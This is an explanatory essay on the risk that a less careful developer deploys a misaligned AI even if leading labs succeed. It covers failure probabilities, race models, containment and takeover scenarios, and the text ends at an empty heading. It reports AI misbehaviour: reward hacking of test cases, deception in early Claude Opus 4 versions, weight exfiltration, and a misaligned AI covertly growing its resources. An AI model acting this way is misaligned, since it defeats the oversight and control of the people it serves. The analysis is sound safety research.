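# Whether some developer will deploy a misaligned AI even if the leading labs succeed

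## The claim and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and a misaligned AI is one that pursues other goals. Most discussion of the problem concerns the leading labs, the few companies with the most capable models at a given time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who say that alignment will go well usually mean that it will go well at these labs. But smaller companies, governments and universities also train models, and many more people alter models that someone else has released. Even if every leading lab learned to align its systems, one of these other developers might still deploy a misaligned one.

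The claim is that this possibility is a reason to do hedging work, and a reason even for someone who expects the leading labs to succeed. Hedging work aims to make an AI's values less harmful in case it turns out misaligned. One might try, for example, to ensure that an AI which ignores its developer's goals at least has no wish to thwart everyone else's. Spelled out, the claim has four steps:

1. Some developer deploys a misaligned AI.
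2. That AI gains influence, meaning enough money, computing power or control over people and institutions to matter.
3. Hedging work done beforehand would have improved its values.
4. The work beats other uses of the same effort.

Any of these can fail while the rest hold. If alignment methods become so cheap and easy to copy that every developer uses them, nobody will deploy a misaligned AI, and it won't matter how much influence one would have gained or how well anyone had prepared its values. Or a misaligned AI might run on a small firm's rented server, with no money and no access to anything important, and the firm might shut it down within the week. In that case the AI's values would make no difference, even if they were excellent.

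A misaligned AI might also gain a lot of influence but have values that hedging work never affected, because its developer trained it from scratch on other data or because the developer's own training erased any traits the model had inherited. The reach of hedging work is the chance that work done in one place shapes the AI that turns out misaligned elsewhere. Evidence that misaligned AIs will exist has no bearing on reach. Even hedging work that slightly improves the misaligned AI could be a poor choice if the same researchers could have prevented more harm by giving small developers a free tool for testing their models.

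The value of hedging work is roughly the chance that a misaligned AI exists, times the chance that it gains influence if it does, times reach, times the good that better values would then do. As an invented example, someone might be 95% sure that such an AI will exist, give it a 10% chance of influence and put reach at 5%. The product is just under half a percent, before any estimate of how much good the better values would do. If that good is enormous, hedging may still be worthwhile, so a small product does not settle how it compares with other work. But near-certainty that a misaligned AI will exist is not enough to make the case for hedging.

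### Open weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, until the model does what the developer wants. Most leading labs keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use those models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can run and alter it. The think tank CFG warns in *Beyond the binary* that nobody can take such a model back once it is released.

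The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. Companies use it to turn a raw model into a polite assistant, and an outsider who has the weights can use it to change how that assistant behaves.

Safeguards are the trained refusals and external filters that developers use to stop a model from giving harmful help. Refusals are part of the model, while a filter is a separate program that checks inputs and outputs. The filter normally runs on the company's computers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Both kinds of safeguard can fail, even at the companies that take the most care over them. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated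 attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time. The 2026 edition found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model's weights are open, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

A model that has lost its safeguards is not necessarily misaligned. It may be dangerous because it does exactly what the person running it wants.

### Unintended goals, harmful users and missing tests

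The claim concerns only AI with unintended goals, which is one of three things that people who worry about careless developers often confuse. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, use "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Their example is an AI that gives confident answers that withstand the scrutiny of its human overseers, although it knows the answers are wrong. They define "knowingly" broadly, to include biases that training has made instinctive and cases where training has led a system to believe honestly that its developer is mistaken and that some harmful action is good.

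Mild cases of misalignment have already appeared in products. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases". The model finds ways to pass a programmer's tests without making the code work, which nobody at Anthropic wanted.

An AI that obeys a harmful user differs from a misaligned one. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who uses an AI to attack critical infrastructure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), gives a more extreme example in which a doomsday cult builds an AI, "ChaosGPT", to destroy the world. He reserves the phrase "gone rogue" for an AI that seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, so ChaosGPT does not qualify, even though an onlooker could hardly tell the difference.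 In another of his examples, a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army and it invades a neighbouring country, as the dictator wished. The general is still obeying at that point, but it has gone rogue if it then refuses to hand the army back.

Whether an altered copy of an open-weight model is misaligned should be judged by the intentions of whoever trained it last. If someone fine-tunes a model to be malicious and succeeds, the resulting AI is obeying a harmful developer, so it is not misaligned. A model fine-tuned to write advertisements is misaligned if it deceives its owner for purposes of its own.

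An AI deployed without adequate testing can cause harm even if it has no bad goals and no bad user. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They call this a mistake, and they expect ordinary safety engineering, above all testing, to deal with most such cases, because nothing in the system is working against the engineers. But a developer that skips the tests may also release a misaligned AI. Leike reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic mitigated before release. A developer that never looked for deception would have released those versions unchanged. A survey that finds many developers testing badly therefore gives some support to the first step of the argument, but neither it nor reports of criminals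 using an open-weight model for fraud would show that any of the models has goals of its own.

The three also overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle its own weights out of the company. Progress on one problem may also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think an approach could in principle avoid this. An AI that reliably does what its operator wants is more useful to a malicious operator. The leading labs could therefore succeed completely at alignment and still increase the danger from harmful users. This is a serious problem, but hedging work does little about it.

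### What success at the leading labs would mean

Carlsmith counts an actor as having solved the alignment problem when it has built superintelligent AI agents, can safely get them to do their most useful work, and has access to the main benefits, all without a loss of control. Superintelligent agents are vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task, and a loss of control is an outcome in which rogue AIs end up as the dominant actors on the planet. His definition does not require that the AIs share every human value, that safety last forever, or that anyone else be safe. He writes that one actor's success is "very much not enough" to prevent a loss of control afterwards. By the time one actor succeeds, a rogue AI may already be loose, the successful actor may have too little power compared with more reckless ones, or its method may be too slow to keep up in a race.

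The leading labs succeed, then, if each of them meets Carlsmith's standard with its own systems. What every other developer does remains open.

Some people who say alignment is going well have a nearer target in mind. Leike thinks his team needs to build a model that is as good as the team at alignment research, and that the team has reason to trust with that research. That model can then take on the rest, so the team doesn't have to align a superintelligence directly. This is much less than Carlsmith asks for, and someone who is confident of reaching it has not yet claimed much about the later stages.

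At the start of 2026, some researchers were more hopeful than they had been for years. Leike said he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving, for example by threatening to shut it down, and another AI judges the transcript. Anthropic's models improved markedly on this measure between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's best, though Leike called the measure very imperfect. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further, arguing in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) that getting AIs to follow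 their developers' intent "is basically happening". He had left his safety job in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

Few went that far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic found current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Leike himself thought that researchers were still working "on easy mode", since people can read and understand what today's models produce but may not be able to understand what later models produce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, according to Transformer. In March, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argued that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough for the rising stakes.

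By autumn the mood was darker. In September an essay on OpenAI's website called for "extreme caution" and raised the concern that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. *The Curve Bends You* (October 2026), a report from a conference of AI researchers and policy people, described lab employees as "freaking out", partly because of the July attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which OpenAI had traced to its own agents. So the confident optimists for whom the claim is meant were easier to find in January than in October. However many of them there are, the question is what they should do if they are right about the leading labs.

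### From backup plans to a case for optimists

The hedging idea began as a plan for pessimistic scenarios. Lukas Finnveden set it out in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (January 2024) as one of the backup plans for misaligned AI, for worlds where alignment proves very difficult and coordination fails to stop people from building powerful misaligned systems. If misaligned AIs are going to seize power, or at least have the option, he would still prefer some of them to others. He asked which properties one would want such AIs to have (one candidate is a lack of spite) and how anyone could instill those properties in AIs they had failed to make safe.

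Finnveden argued that developers who cannot control what an AI wants might still be able to make it less spiteful, because some traits may be much easier to instil than others. Corrigibility, the willingness to let humans correct the AI or switch it off, might be an unnatural property that training rarely produces. A simple trait such as a lack of spite might still appear often under some kinds of training, and researchers could find out which kinds by experiment. He said that all these schemes would be significantly worse than building AI that is aligned and accepts correction.

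Hedging plans were originally framed for worlds where alignment is nearly impossible and coordination also fails. Someone who gives alignment a 90% chance of going well has little use for them, because those worlds get less than 10% of the probability. But when there are many developers, hedging can be useful even if alignment is achievable, because one of them may still fail to align its AI. A person can consistently believe that a good alignment method will exist and that some developer will not use it.

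Remarks by two prominent optimists lend some support to the claim. Leike says in a footnote that making an evil version of Claude, just as smart as the original, "would be pretty easy", because the simple interventions that improve a model's behaviour can also worsen it. Garriga-Alonso finds it really difficult to make a model dishonest or evil by prompting alone, and says it takes fine-tuning. But both are describing deliberate corruption, in which the developer intends the harm. Whether careless fine-tuning has similar effects is a separate question that experiments can address.

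In Finnveden's scenario, the people who do the hedging work can also be the ones who build the AI that turns out misaligned, so they choose its training data. The extension loses this advantage. In a world of many developers, the misaligned AI belongs to someone else, very possibly someone who skipped alignment training altogether and would be unlikely to add training against spite. The hedging work would have to reach the AI without that developer's help, perhaps through an open-weight model or a public dataset. The misaligned AI is also less certain to have influence. Finnveden was considering misaligned AIs in a position to take over, whereas a careless developer's AI would appear in a world where stronger, aligned AIs may already be operating.

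One of the two standard replies to this argument is that the first aligned AI will stop the misaligned ones. A lab with safe superintelligent help could find misaligned systems and shut them down, or keep anyone from deploying them. Containment here means efforts of this sort. Carlsmith grants that superintelligent help could be used this way, and adds that some of the means, such as extensive top-down control, are frightening in themselves.

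The other reply is that everyone will adopt a method that works. Hardly any developer wants a machine that ignores its developer, and Carlsmith points out that the incentive to avoid losing control applies to most actors, so better information or shared techniques might get a reckless one to act more safely. Adoption then depends largely on the alignment tax, researchers' term for the extra time and money that safety requires. A developer that would gladly use a free method may well reject one that delays its product by six months.

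## Theory: the chance that at least one of many developers fails

Suppose that n developers each deploy an AI, and that each has a probability p of deploying a misaligned one. A single developer avoids this with probability 1 − p. If the developers are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n avoid it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one fails is what remains:

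P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The following examples use invented numbers. If 20 developers each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 64%. If each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure drops to about 18%. If four careful developers each have a 1% chance of failing and 16 others each have a 10% chance, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^4 × 0.9^16, or about 18%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 82%.

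The mixed group, with a few careful labs and many others, is closest to the situation the claim describes. If the four careful developers became perfect, the chance of at least one failure would fall only from 82% to 81%, because almost all the risk comes from the other 16. But the 81% depends on the invented 10% chance of failure for each of those 16. If each had a 1% chance instead, the chance of at least one failure among them would be only 15%.

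For any fixed p above zero, the chance of at least one failure approaches certainty as n grows. People often put this more loosely, saying that with enough developers, somebody is bound to slip up. But the chance can rise slowly. If each developer has a 5% chance of failing, 14 developers are enough to make at least one failure more likely than not. At 1% it takes 69, and there may never be 69 developers whose AIs are capable enough to matter.

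### When developers share a method

Real developers are not independent. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and often build on the same open-weight models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 developers all use the same alignment method, which has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each developer still has a 0.5% chance of failing through its own mistakes, and the chance of at least one failure is about 10%. If it doesn't work, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance of at least one failure is about 88%. Averaging the two gives an overall chance of about 49%.

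The average risk per developer here is 5.25%, halfway between 0.5% and 10%. If twenty developers each had that risk independently, the chance of at least one failure would be 66%. Sharing a method lowers that chance to 49%, even though each developer's average risk stays the same.

Sharing a method makes it less likely that any developer fails because it concentrates the failures in fewer possible futures. The expected number of failures is the same either way, at 20 × 5.25%, or about one. If the developers are independent, most possible futures contain one or two failures. If they share a method, hardly any of them fail when the method is good, but several fail at once when it is bad. The chance that five or more fail is about 0.3% for independent developers and 2.2% for those who share a method. In the extreme case, where all 20 succeed or fail together, the chance of any failure is only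 5.25%, but any failure means that all 20 fail. Whether that is better than independent failures depends on how much worse several misaligned AIs are than one.

When developers share a method, the leading labs' success is also evidence about the other developers. Suppose four of the 20 developers are leading labs, and all four succeed. This would be no evidence about the other 16 if developers were independent, but with a shared method it is some evidence that the method works. In the invented example, the four successes raise the chance that the method works from 50% to 60%, which lowers the chance that at least one of the other 16 fails from 45% to 37%. Someone optimistic about the leading labs should therefore be somewhat more optimistic about the other developers, provided that they use the same method, since the success of a lab that spent heavily on alignment is little evidence about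 a firm that will spend nothing.

Sharing technology may also encourage developers to deploy too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that decide when to deploy an AI whose safety is uncertain. In the model, firms are tempted to deploy too early in order to be first to market, and they are more likely to do so as their technologies become more correlated. If developers behave this way, sharing might raise the average p even while it makes failures more likely to occur together, and the comparison above, which held the average fixed, would make sharing look better than it is.

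### What n should count

Counting developers rather than models makes sense if failure comes mostly from how an organisation works, since ten models from one careless company share the same staff and skip the same tests. But a developer that releases a new model every few months takes a new risk each time, so p must be stated for a fixed period. If the chance that at least one developer fails is 5% per year, independent from year to year, it is about 40% over a decade.

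The number of models is much larger if modified copies are counted. A thousand fine-tuned versions of one open-weight model, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being misaligned, would have a 99% chance of including at least one misaligned version. But independence is least plausible here, because the copies inherit most of their behaviour from the same original and many owners make only slight changes. A thousand copies may therefore carry little more risk than a few dozen separate models. Observation and experiment are needed to establish how many capable copies exist and how much further training changes them.

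One can also count failures per use instead of per developer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even a very small failure rate can lead to many failures when people use a system millions of times, and that an AI able to copy itself could spread a single failure widely. Both points are true, but a model that misbehaves once in a million conversations does not obviously pursue goals of its own. The claim that some developer will deploy a misaligned AI depends on whether some system has unintended goals that persist long enough to influence anything.

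*Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for showing that an AI system is safe to deploy, applies the same formula to the many AI subsystems that one developer might run, but rejects it as naive because the probabilities change as events unfold. Developers may notice a failed attempt, such as an AI trying to copy its own weights out of the company, and then watch all similar systems more closely. Similarly, if one developer catches a misaligned model in testing and publishes what it found, other developers could check for the same fault before they release anything. A warning that comes after a developer has deployed a misaligned AI is too late to prevent the first failure, though it may prevent the next.

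Capability matters most in deciding what to count in n, which should include only systems that could gain influence if they were misaligned. If the threshold is set at the level of the best models at the time, only the leading labs qualify, and n falls to zero because the claim assumes those labs succeed. The claim holds only if some level of capability is high enough to be dangerous and low enough for less careful developers to reach. That level may rise over time if aligned AIs make the world harder to harm.

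Some misaligned systems might have no single developer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a case in which one group deploys a powerful AI that lacks some key ability, and combining it with another group's work turns out to be dangerous. Nobody had planned to build the combined system, so nobody tried to align it. The formula counts only individual developers, so it leaves out this kind of failure and in that respect understates the risk.

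### The unilateralist's curse

The arithmetic assumes a value for p without explaining where it comes from. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives one explanation that doesn't require greed or carelessness. It describes several people who care only about the common good, each of whom has the power to do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the value of the action and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error centred on zero.

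If the true value is negative, nobody should act, but a single person with a large enough error will act anyway. The chance that at least one person does so is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of people and p is the chance that any one of them mistakes a harmful action for a good one. In the paper's example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which makes p about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is then about one half with four people and 97% with 20. The outcome depends on the most optimistic member's estimate, even if the group's average estimate is accurate. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, and it was enough for one grazier, Thomas Austin, to think that a few would do little harm.

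Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. People can pool what they know, or take a vote. They can also require a higher estimated value before acting. Under one set of assumptions, a person should act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 when there are two people, and 1 when there are four. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines.

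*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the curse applies only to people who naively follow their own impressions. A careful reasoner notices that her choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others presumably think the action is bad, so she holds back. But if everyone holds back for this reason, their inaction is no longer evidence of what they think, and she may as well trust her own judgment. The solution is for people who think the action is good to take it only some of the time. In the post's example, 15 people each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and those who think the action is good take it with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formulas, if the action is harmful, the chance that somebody takes it is then 43%, compared with 99% for naive people. This chance levels off near 42% as the group grows, and under other assumptions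 it can even fall as people join.

Bostrom and colleagues knew of this reasoning but doubted that real people could carry it out. They also conceded that history does not clearly favour conformity, since a good deal of progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this point. The objection bears on whether people should defer to the group, but it does little to weaken the prediction that somebody will act.

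The curse describes the release of open weights fairly well, because one release makes a model available to everyone even if all the other developers hold back. It describes the deployment of a misaligned AI much less well, because the theory assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Each developer deploys a different system, and one may be aligned while another is not. A developer therefore learns less about its own system from a rival's decision to deploy or wait than it would if both were deciding whether to reveal the same secret. Companies also don't act purely for the common good. A firm that needs revenue has a reason to overrate its product's safety, which would bias its errors toward deploying unsafe systems.

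### The race to be first

Competition is the other obvious source of p. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

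The solution is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Lower safety also makes the reward for winning less certain, but this hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that expression is 1 or more. Below full safety, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). It rises as more teams join, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from a dangerous product.

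The formulas for the model's three states of knowledge give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In every row, the danger increases with the number of teams. It also increases when teams know how close their rivals are, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

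However, extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

The model's biggest flaw for this question is that the race ends when one developer finishes, so only the winner's AI can do any harm. The claim is about developers who finish later, after the front-runners have succeeded. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, call the model's assumption about harm extreme, since the losers' unaligned systems could also do significant harm. In their own version, with two competitors, part of the risk depends on how safe the loser is.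 For plausible values, the danger rises steadily as that part grows. Losers tend to be the less capable competitors, who cut more corners, and each competitor is tempted to rely on the other's caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people played a game with safe and unsafe ways to develop AI, found that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development.

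Emery and colleagues also object that in the older model, the smallest lead guarantees victory. When luck plays a larger part, information often makes the race safer, because competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less hard. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise find that secrecy is harmful. They model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium and racing no longer is one. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. The older finding that ignorance is safer therefore seems to depend on assuming that competitors make a single decision and that the leader is certain to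 win, and it would be a poor basis for policy.

The finding on the number of developers has held up better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms in their model may race even when they expect the prize to be worth less than nothing, since a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The scenario starts by assuming 75% for three labs at full speed, so only the direction of change is of interest. Gan divides a fixed industry hazard among the labs, so the increase comes purely from incentives.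 If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, the labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

So a new developer can add to the danger both by being another chance of failure and by making the others hurry. If going from 10 developers to 20 also raised each one's risk from 5% to 7%, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 40% to 77%. If each one's risk stayed at 5%, it would rise to 64%. These invented numbers probably exaggerate the effect for small developers. A company that fine-tunes a model to handle insurance claims is not competing for the prize in any of these theoretical models and has little effect on how fast the leaders move.

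Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. He notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. That omission is serious for anyone worried about careless developers, because publication would slow the leading labs but also increase n, the number of developers.

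### If alignment becomes cheap and standard

With 20 developers, the chance of at least one failure is high only if p stays at several percent for at least some of them, and it might not. Hardly any developer wants a misaligned AI, so if researchers find an inexpensive alignment method that comes built into the usual training software, a developer might have to make a deliberate effort to avoid it. Then p would fall for everyone, including developers who never think about alignment.

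For 20 independent developers to have less than a 5% chance of any failure, each must have less than about a 0.26% chance of failing, or 1 in 390. That standard is demanding, but less so if developers share a method. In the earlier example, raising the method's chance of working from 50% to 95% would reduce the chance of at least one failure from 49% to 13%.

Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although evidence of the measures' long-term effectiveness is limited. It is less clear whether anyone would pay to build a safety method for everybody else. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI to several competing businesses. Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the supplier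 may spend too little, because its safety work benefits all the businesses and it doesn't capture the full value of that work. The paper considers toxic output and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks, for which a supplier's incentives could be weaker still.

More productive safety research may also lead developers to go faster. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace, but they speed up and the risk falls only to 66%. This weakens the case for optimism, though better safety research still lowers the risk overall.

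A bigger difficulty is that one holdout can undo most of the benefit. Suppose 19 developers adopt the method and each has a 0.1% chance of failure, while the last ignores it and has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one failure is about 22%, almost all of it due to the holdout. A low cost would persuade developers who would otherwise find the method too expensive. It would not persuade a developer who thinks the problem is imaginary, or help one who adopts the method and then unknowingly breaks it during later training. To bring the chance of any failure close to zero, a method would have to be cheap, survive careless handling and be easy to check.

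A search of research preprints found no published probability that some developer will deploy a misaligned AI even if the leading labs succeed, though a forecast may exist elsewhere. Estimates of AI catastrophe, such as the one in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), set neither an upper nor a lower limit on this probability. They count only futures in which misaligned systems disempower humanity, which requires far more than deploying a misaligned AI, but they also include futures in which the leading labs themselves fail.

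## Theory: what one misaligned AI could do among aligned ones

How much a misaligned AI can do depends on which other AIs exist when it is released. If a small firm releases one before any other capable AIs exist, only people can oppose it. The same AI released two years later might face thousands of aligned systems, some far more capable than it, that guard networks, look for fraud and compete for the same work. These systems might prevent it from achieving any of its goals.

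Some well-known arguments about AI takeover assume that the AIs are all on one side. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could still be a threat, because they could come to outnumber humans and control more resources. But they would have this advantage only if they coordinated against us. If most AIs are aligned, the misaligned ones would be outnumbered. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, a post arguing against AI doom, says that a single AI could control the world only if it were better than the vast majority of people and other AIs. The commenter thinks this is extremely unlikely because specialists outperform generalists.

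However, an AI needs much less power to gain influence than to control the world. If it could credibly threaten to release a pathogen, it would have plenty of influence even if it had no hope of ruling anyone.

### Containment

In 2022 Karnofsky divided the companies and governments that might build powerful AI into cautious actors, who take misalignment very seriously, and incautious ones, who don't. He hoped the cautious actors together would always have enough power to contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping such AI from causing a catastrophe once it was deployed.

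To do this, cautious actors must move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, and slowly enough that they don't cause a disaster themselves. Karnofsky compares this to racing through a minefield where a single mine endangers all the runners. Dropping out is no solution, because the most powerful systems would then probably belong to the incautious. He thinks cautious actors need to do the following:

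- Put far more work into alignment than it takes to sell a product. A model can behave well in ordinary use and still have dangerous aims that it would pursue only when nobody could stop it.
- Measure how dangerous AI systems are, and demonstrate the danger to other developers so that they slow down.
- Avoid races, for example by merging or by agreeing to share safety research.
- Share information selectively. Safety techniques should spread widely, but companies must protect their model weights even from state hackers.
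- Help to set up worldwide monitoring of AI projects, which governments could back with sanctions or, in the worst case, military force.
- Deploy AI promptly once it is safe, so that it can help with everything else on the list.

Deploying safe AIs quickly does the most to limit what a careless developer's AI can achieve. If safe AIs have already found and patched most security holes, a misaligned AI of similar power will have trouble finding new ones. It will also find it harder to make money and win allies. Karnofsky would still find the situation nerve-wracking, even if safety added only about 10% to the effort of building a powerful system, because so many developers might skip that extra work.

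He also doubts that commercial incentives would lead companies to do all this. A lab could align its own AI perfectly and then use it only to write software for paying customers. So even if the leading labs succeed at aligning their own AIs, they may not contain a misaligned one deployed by someone else.

### Why aligned AIs might fail to defend

Scholars of war use the balance between attack and defence to judge how likely countries are to fight. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the idea to AI by comparing a system's capacity to harm society with its capacity to prevent harm. Where attack is much easier than defence, a weak attacker can hurt a strong defender.

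Steven Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. His argument runs as follows:

1. The balance between attack and defence often favours attack.
2. People don't fully trust even good AGIs, so they hold back the freedom and resources that a strong defence needs.
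3. Responsible owners are reluctant to use their AGIs aggressively.
4. The world therefore needs to prevent bad AGIs from arising in the first place, and the measures that might achieve this are so extreme that people probably won't take them.

Byrnes doesn't expect better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society to solve the problem. The remedies he considers are forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, and building an enormous defence system after a first catastrophe.

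The second and third steps would hold back even a much more capable defender. Suppose a misaligned AI can act within minutes, while the people in charge of an aligned one need two days to approve a response. The aligned AI might be better at every task and still respond too late. In another post, which Max Ra quotes in a comment, Byrnes lists other advantages of an out-of-control AGI. It can steal, lie and start pandemics, and it doesn't have to settle disagreements among the people it works for.

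Otto Barten and Sammy Martin's *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) describes how the law would also limit what aligned AIs could do to stop a misaligned one. An AI that obeys its owner has to obey the law too, because the owner is liable for what it does. A security company's AI could protect its clients' servers but would have few rights to act elsewhere. A police AI could act only after someone had broken a law, and only inside its own country. An army's AI could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. If a misaligned AI could gain power without committing any crime, perhaps by persuasion alone, none of these AIs could lawfully stop it.

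Barten and Martin acknowledge that defenders also gain from acting lawfully, since they may have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. They add that a defender can lawfully shut down an AI if its owner agrees. This helps a good deal when a developer is careless, because most firms would presumably welcome help if they learned their own product was misaligned. But they would be hard to convince, particularly if the AI is profitable and the evidence is ambiguous.

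### Whether the first to attack wins

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) assumes that alignment succeeds. He expects the people in charge of AGI projects to build systems that follow their orders, partly because this seems easier than giving an AI good values and partly because such people like power. If AI improves fairly slowly, no single project can stop all the others without great risk, including nuclear war. AGIs will then spread to more and more owners. Eventually one of them will order an AGI to hide, build automated factories, make itself more intelligent and develop new weapons. Herd thinks the first to do this probably wins, so even peaceful owners will be afraid to wait.

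He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, although all would do better if they cooperated. In his version, people play only once and the number of players keeps growing. After discussing the post with readers, he concluded that the danger was obvious enough for the first groups with AGI to try to stop the spread of AGI, even at considerable risk. He thinks a handful of governments with their own AIs could coexist for some time, but not indefinitely.

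In the attack Herd worries about, the AI does exactly what its owner tells it to. The danger comes from a harmful user, not from misalignment, so hedging work would do little about it. Herd expects technical alignment mostly to work, so he thinks attacks by misaligned AGIs, which Byrnes focuses on, are less likely.

But a misaligned AI could also hide and grow without being ordered to. What it could achieve this way depends on how fast it grows compared with everyone else. Suppose the AI starts with 1% of the world's resources and everyone else's resources double each year. If the AI's resources double every six months, it needs about six and a half years to match everyone else's combined resources, which gives others plenty of time to notice. If they double every month, it needs about seven months. An AI that starts with a millionth of the world's resources, which is more realistic for a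 small firm's product, needs 20 years at the slower rate and about 22 months at the faster one.

Aligned AIs could also grow fast by building factories and improving themselves, and those at leading labs would start far ahead. So the argument depends on their owners choosing slower growth than the attacker, perhaps because they don't want to fill the countryside with robot factories, or because they fear losing control of their own AIs.

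### When the majority can copy the minority

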